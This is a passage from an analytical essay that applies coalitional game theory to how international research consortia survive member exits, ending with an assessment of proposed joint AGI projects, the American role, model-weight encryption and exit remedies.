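Alone, A and B are worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, A and C 5.67, and B and C 4.86. For a stable division to exist, the full consortium must be worth at least half the sum of these values, which is 8.5. It exceeds this by 1.9, compared with 1.5 when no member could fail. Losing a member hurts a pair more than the full consortium, because the pair has nothing left, while three members can carry on as two.

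The same effect can restore a core. When v(AB) rose to 11.5, no division of 12 was stable. If each member faces a 2 per cent chance of removal, the pairs lose just enough value for a stable division to exist, and A and B have a reason to keep C as a reserve.

This stability depends on the members committing before they know who will be removed. Once all three have survived, A and B can again produce 11.5 without C, and the core is empty. A rule such as ITER's ten-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal would help, as long as the members obeyed it and the risk had passed before the bar ended.

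Bachrach and colleagues also give the example of a message sent along a chain of three links. Each link works with a probability of one half, so the whole chain works only one time in eight. Adding a direct link with the same reliability raises the chance of success to nine in sixteen. A consortium that relies on one member for each essential component resembles the chain. A second supplier costs more, but it can protect the project against a departure that no side payment would prevent.

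### Shared shocks and unknown probabilities

Members' risks of removal are often correlated. Most of CERN's members, for example, were in recession in 2009. Suppose three members each face a 10 per cent yearly risk of removal but always leave together. An analyst who wrongly treated these risks as independent would put the chance that all three stay for ten years at 0.04 instead of 0.35, and the chance that none remains at 0.28 instead of 0.65. The analyst would also put the consortium's average value at the end of the period at 2.2 instead of 4.2, because independent removals can leave a single member, which produces nothing alone.

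A shared shock also weakens the members who would have to pay for a concession. If a recession costs all three members 3.5, their original shares fall to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A and B could produce only 1 without C, so they still gain by paying C to stay. But B has little left to pay with, and its parliament may be looking for cuts.

Habis and Herings's model can represent correlation between coalition values because it specifies all the values together for each state. Granot's earlier model specified a separate distribution for each coalition, which doesn't show whether the values rise and fall together. Using Habis and Herings's model still requires listing the states and estimating their probabilities.

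Those estimates are weak for political events. Twenty years without a serious shock in a country is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 14 per cent. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to handle unknown probabilities. Each coalition uses past observations to define a set of plausible distributions. An agreement must then give the coalition at least the highest average value it could have under any of those distributions.

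With enough observations, an agreement that passes this test is also very likely to pass under the true distribution. But the guarantee weakens as the number of coalitions grows. Seven members can form 126 smaller coalitions. If each coalition's estimate has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the true distribution, the chance that none misses is about 28 per cent. The method also assumes that the total for the full consortium is known, and that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Elections held decades apart under different party systems don't provide such observations.

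Members may also disagree because they have seen different things. In *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fele and colleagues (2023) let each member keep its observations private, so one member can consider an agreement stable while another does not. They then put an upper bound on the probability that a new event will make some coalition want to leave. Their method also relies on independent observations. In a consortium, C's government will usually know more than its partners about its own budget and chances of re-election, and may prefer not to tell them.

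Promises can fail for domestic reasons even when they benefit each country as a whole. After the shock of 3.5, A benefits from paying C 0.4, but A's finance ministry might still refuse. The weak sequential core treats A as one actor, so it would not account for this refusal.

### When a leaver can still use the results

All these models also assume that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what the remaining members do. Suppose C could still read the project's published results after leaving, and that these are worth 1 to it as long as A and B continue. C then needs at least 1 to stay. After the shock of 3.5, A and B need 8, so the three states need 9 in total, but the consortium has only 8.5. The concession that would have kept C no longer works, and C's exit becomes efficient because the three states have 9 between them if it leaves.

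If A and B would close the project without C, C would have no new results to read after leaving. Its outside option would then be 0, and (4.6, 3.8, 0.1) would still be stable. The prediction therefore depends on what C expects A and B to do if it leaves. They might threaten to close the project, but C would have little reason to believe them, since they would lose 8 by doing so.

In partition function games, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, a coalition's value can depend on how the other members group themselves. An analyst has to estimate many more values than in a characteristic function game: 10 instead of 7 for three members, and 3,263 instead of 127 for seven. To include political shocks, the analyst needs a separate set of values for each state of the world.

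## What this means for a jointly controlled AI project

Researchers have proposed several ways for states to develop advanced AI together. Most aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. No joint AGI project exists yet, but the proposals are detailed enough to analyse, and the most detailed one depends heavily on the United States.

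### The proposals

The philosopher William MacAskill includes a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. His model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies formed in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system.

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important for producing advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

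The United States could take most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, so in practice they would give up rival programmes.

An older idea is a "CERN for AI", a research laboratory that states fund together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a useful alternative model because most uses of AGI would probably be commercial. Other writers prefer the example of Airbus. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposed an international public-private laboratory that would train base models and give them away, and Public AI (2025) described a similar lab "for the rest of the world".

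Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, would let one or more companies, probably American, do the work and encourage investors and governments everywhere to buy shares. Under his open global investment model, a foreign government could leave by selling its shares, and the company would keep the money it had raised. A budget crisis in a shareholding country would therefore do little damage. A new government in the company's home country could do much more damage, because it could change the law or seize the company. Bostrom would discourage seizure through legal protections and by placing data centres in several countries.

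### What governments have started

The closest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit, open-science laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits of Germany and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The laboratory's legal form still needs approval, and the laboratory is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

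The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Each of the seven "gigafactories" that the European Union wants companies to build would have at least 100,000 chips (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). EFAI is a real consortium, but it is small and does not include the United States.

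Other initiatives of 2026 involve less joint control. Six countries and a European computing body are paying for a €388 million supercomputer in Finland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). Seventeen countries endorsed a common agenda for AI in government science (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). At a G7 lunch in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed to President Trump and other leaders a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin (2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*) reported no binding outcome.

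### What a core analysis would need

MacAskill's nine founders could form 511 coalitions, and a core analysis would need a value for each. The United States is absent from 255 of them. If none of those 255 could build AGI, their values would be 0, leaving 256 to estimate.

The founders' outside options are probably worth close to 0 today. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own, though several together could keep some choice over the technology they use. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier, even though he thinks American volatility gives them a reason to try. Europe's planned gigafactories would still run on American chips, and only about €1 billion of the intended €30 billion had been committed when bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding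 for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*).

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) offers a more optimistic plan, in which a group of "bridge powers" would pool data, computing and the expensive first stage of training, and bet on research directions where they need not match the leaders' scale. If that worked, a group without the United States would have a value well above 0. China is a clearer exception. MacAskill would invite it to join later, and if an analyst counts it as a player, some groups without the United States can already build a great deal.

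The list of players is also uncertain. The project would hire a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to develop the AI, and that company might have as much influence over its government as Dassault had over France's. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make Chinese participation more likely. But Forethought's study of Intelsat describes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as currently irreplaceable, so the nine founders might not be able to achieve the project's full value alone.

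Equity makes money easy to transfer between members. If profits were the only benefit, the proposed division could be in the core only if the United States could get at most 52 per cent of the joint total on its own. But members also care about things that equity can't divide, such as military advantage and control over how others use the AI. Even Intelsat had trouble obtaining technical information from American military satellite programmes because of export controls.

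Forethought suggests that AGI's benefits would be so large that even a small fraction would be worth a lot, which would make agreement easier. That may persuade allies who would otherwise get nothing. But it gives the United States no extra reason to share if what it could gain alone grows in the same proportion, because the core depends on how much the allies add.

### Why an indispensable member guarantees a stable division

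Let u be the United States, and suppose that no group without it can build anything and that larger groups never do worse than smaller ones. Then

v(S) = 0 for every coalition S without u

v(S) ≤ v(N) for every coalition S with u

If the United States receives the whole benefit, then x(u) = v(N) and every other member gets 0. The shares add up to v(N), as the core requires. A coalition without the United States receives 0 and could produce only 0, while a coalition that includes it receives v(N) and could produce at most v(N). No coalition could produce more than it receives, so none can block this division. The division is therefore in the core, so the core is never empty.

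The part-time schedules used in the Bondareva-Shapley theorem give the same result. Only coalitions that include the United States produce anything, and the United States has one unit of time to divide among them. So no schedule can produce more than the grand coalition does working full-time.

The allies can still receive part of the project's value. Suppose that A in the three-member example is the United States and could produce 6 alone, while B and C can no longer produce anything without A. The other values stay at 12 for all three, 8 for A and B, and 7 for A and C. B can receive up to 5 and C up to 4, the amounts the project would lose if each left on its own, as long as they take no more than 6 between them. The original division (5, 4, 3) is no longer in the core because A could get 6 alone, but (7, 3, 2) is.

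Suppose next that, with probability p, an election brings in an American government that abandons the whole effort. Every coalition that includes A is then worth (1 − p)v(S) on average, and every other coalition is still worth 0, so all the numbers in the core conditions shrink by the same factor. If p is 0.5, the total falls from 12 to 6 and the shares fall from (7, 3, 2) to (3.5, 1.5, 1), which is again in the core. The result of the test is the same whether p is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

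The new government might instead leave the project and continue alone. A would keep its 6, and B and C would lose everything. The core would still be non-empty, because groups without A would have no value and the full project would be worth at least as much on average as any smaller one. Core stability therefore does not show how likely an election is to end the project.

MacAskill's treaty would be an interim arrangement that ends by 2045, and the United States will hold five presidential elections before then. One of them could bring in a president who leaves the project, as the Trump administration decided to leave 66 international bodies in January 2026. But Intelsat kept its American member for 37 years, under presidents of both parties, until it was privatised in 2001. Both parties had a reason to compete with the Soviet Union for influence, and an AGI project might have similar support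 if they both saw China as the main rival.

### Why outside options could change faster

Intelsat's members had years to respond when their alternatives improved. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Intelsat began to compete with domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

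The founders expected the American lead to shrink, so they agreed in 1964 to renegotiate later. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, although important decisions also needed votes from its allies. Talks on permanent terms opened in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from the American company COMSAT and set a procedure for approving separate satellite systems. This fits the prediction of core analysis that members with better outside options will renegotiate rather than leave.

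Four years of talks could be too slow for AI. In one scenario that MacAskill considers, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 100,000 within a year. Many governments could then build what only the consortium could build before, while staying under the limit of 10²⁷ operations. The draft treaty allows the project to change the limit, but the project would have to notice the improvement in time.

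The allies' importance could also fall quickly. Advanced chip production currently requires machines made by the Dutch company ASML, so the Netherlands may be as indispensable as the United States. If no coalition could build anything without both countries, every way of dividing the whole benefit between those two would be in the core. But Forethought notes that the dependence on ASML's machines could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. A Dutch threat to stop supplying machines would then have much less force.

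Chips are also easier to reuse than the parts of a telescope. Leicht points out that Elon Musk's company xAI now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic. If a state with a data centre on its territory left an AI project, it could use the data centre for another project or rent it out, while a state that left CERN would have little use for a section of the accelerator.

These changes may not all make leaving easier. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. That would make a separate project even harder for most allies to afford and give even the United States a reason to share the cost.

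### What a leaver takes with it

| What the leaver keeps | Effect on the leaver | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Only its future subscription | Saves money, loses access | Must replace the money |
| Knowledge and trained staff | Can start its own project sooner | May lose staff, but keep the methods |
| Chips and data centres | Can train or run models at once | Lose computing capacity |
| Model weights | Starts with a finished model | Keep the model only if they have a copy, and face a competitor |

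When Germany left the Square Kilometre Array, it withdrew its future payments but did not leave with a telescope. A state that left an AI project with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set by training that make the model work, would have the project's main product. Anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and making one costs almost nothing compared with training.

Once training is complete, members' ability to leave with a copy of the model can make a stable agreement impossible. Suppose A could earn 9 with its own copy, and B and C could earn 5 together with theirs. Separately they would earn 14 in total, but jointly only 12, so no division of the joint earnings would give both sides as much as they could get by leaving, and the core would be empty. If competition between the two copies cut their earnings to 6 and 4, the joint project would again be worth more. The value of leaving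 depends on whether the other side also has a working model, which makes this a game in partition function form.

MacAskill would make it harder to leave with the weights by encrypting them and giving each founder a part, if this proves technically feasible. Decryption would need six of the nine founders, so the United States couldn't do it alone, but the other eight could do it without the United States. Half of the project's data centres would also be on those eight founders' territory. The United States might therefore be indispensable only until the first AGI was ready. The safeguard is incomplete because a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, which may give its host a chance to copy the weights, and because engineers who leave would still know how they built the model.

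The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to take full control. The switches make defection less attractive to a government that wants to use the AI, but they give a government that no longer wants it no reason to stay. If each leader could use the switches alone, an election in any of the nine countries could bring in a leader who stops the project.

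### Remedies for each cause of exit

MacAskill's draft treaty has no rule for leaving. The table shows how well some common remedies would work against the main causes.

| Remedy | Better outside option | Budget crisis | New government that wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable contributions | Help if the others can afford them | Help | Little effect |
| Reserve fund | Little effect | Covers a short gap | Gives the others time |
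| Multi-year appropriations | Little effect | Help | Last until a legislature cancels them |
| Notice period | Delays the exit | Little effect if payments stop | Helps if the government changes again in time |
| Exit charge | Works up to its size | Helps if the government would pay it | Works only if large |
| Right to continue | Protects the others | Protects the others | Protects the others |

Money problems are the easiest to plan for, at least in a small project. The private partners' €800 million for EFAI comes to €160 million a year, so the members could reasonably save enough to cover a missed payment. MacAskill's project would be far larger. If the United States paid 52 per cent of a $1 trillion training run, its share would be $520 billion, about 3,000 times what Congress provided for ITER in 2026. No government is likely to hold that much money in reserve. Without the American payment,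 the other investors would have to more than double their own payments.

Multi-year appropriations would have prevented the accidental cut to ITER in 2007, because the money would already have been approved. They offer less protection against a new majority, since Congress can take back money that an agency hasn't yet committed. Intelsat's approach may have been safer because much of the U.S. money did not depend on an annual vote. The United States took part through COMSAT, which Congress created but which raised $200 million from private investors. MacAskill's plan to sell equity to companies could likewise make part of an AI project's funding independent of annual votes.

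Contributions that adjust with circumstances can deal with changes in members' outside options as well as their budgets. Intelsat based votes on how much each member used the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries joined and used them more. MacAskill's proposal would keep the American share of votes at 52 per cent until the permanent agreement, even if such changes occurred. Amending the treaty would need two-thirds of the votes, so the other members, with at most 48 per cent, could not do it without the United States.

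Exit charges work best at preventing withdrawals caused by a shortage of money. In the earlier example, C pays a subscription of 5 for a benefit of 8 and leaves when λ, the value at home of one unit of public money, exceeds 1.6. If C had to pay 2 a year after leaving, it would stay until λ exceeded 8/3, or about 2.7, because the charge would also come out of its scarce money. But a new government that saw no benefit in the project would still leave, because it would then pay 2 instead of 5.

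A charge on the United States would also be hard to collect. Enforcement is one of the major decisions in MacAskill's treaty, so the United States could block it with its own votes. Making a departing member forfeit equity it had already paid for would be more practical, provided the project held that equity where the member couldn't seize it. Members may resist such a term. Intelsat's first agreements, for example, required the later permanent agreements to protect each member's investment.

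A notice period would have to last about four years to guarantee American voters another say before their country left, because a one-year notice given soon after a presidential election would end long before the next one. In AI, four years may be long enough for the departing member to train a rival model with what it learns from its partners in the meantime. The project could limit that member's access to new work, but the member would then have less reason to keep paying.

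Of these remedies, only a right to continue still helps after the United States has left. It would have to include a copy of the weights, enough chips outside American territory and permission to use the project's inventions. The other members would also need engineers who could maintain the model, which is a problem if the contractor is an American company, because the US government can order it to stop work. Forethought's proposal covers the weights and the data centres but has no plan for replacing the contractor.

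This right can also affect the core, because a backup that is too good would give the allies a reason to leave. Suppose the division is (7, 3, 2) and the chance of an American exit is 20 per cent. B and C together receive 5 if A stays and nothing if it leaves, or 4 on average. If they could produce 4 without A, their average would rise to 4.8, and the division would remain in the core. But if they could produce more than 6 without A, no division of the 12 would satisfy both them and A, which can get 6 alone.

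The members could reduce this problem by allowing B and C to use the backup only if A left first. Leaving would then not give B or C access to it. MacAskill's encryption wouldn't enforce that condition, because any six founders could decrypt the weights whether or not the United States had left. Enforcing it would require a technical lock that opened only after the United States left, or a court that all the members would obey.

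### Whether core analysis should still come first

Core analysis is worth keeping as a first test, partly because it can reject bad terms quickly. Someone who estimated that the United States could obtain 60 per cent of the benefit alone would know at once that 52 per cent of the profits was too little without other advantages. The test also limits what the allies can ask for. In the example, B can't expect more than 5 for long, because A and C would do better without it.

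Core analysis may be more useful for a project like EFAI, where no single country is obviously indispensable. Its seven states could form 127 coalitions, and there may be no stable way to divide the benefits among them. An analyst would still have to account for EFAI's commitment to open science, because a member that left might lose only influence, jobs and access to staff.

The main argument against using core analysis first is that a project with the United States could pass automatically and so appear safer than it is. The test could also encourage a worse design. If the allies have the means to continue alone, a coalition without the United States is worth more, which can only shrink the core or leave it unchanged. A designer who wanted the largest possible core would therefore keep the allies dependent on the United States, the country whose exit would harm them most.

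Core analysis also assigns a coalition the same value whether its members leave or the other members leave them. This may be a reasonable simplification for a telescope, but in an AI project, the treaty and the location of the weights could make the two situations very different for the same group of states.

The coalition values already include some of the information that the test leaves out. In the example where A is indispensable, they show how much value would remain after each exit.

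| Member that leaves | What the others could still produce | Loss to the project |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 4 |

An analyst can multiply each loss by a rough probability of exit. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of leaving, the expected loss from A's departure is 1.2, more than B's and C's combined. The probabilities would be guesses, but A's exit would be the largest risk unless B were at least 2.4 times as likely to leave as A, or C at least three times. Analysts who start with core analysis should do this calculation next, before anyone describes the project as stable.
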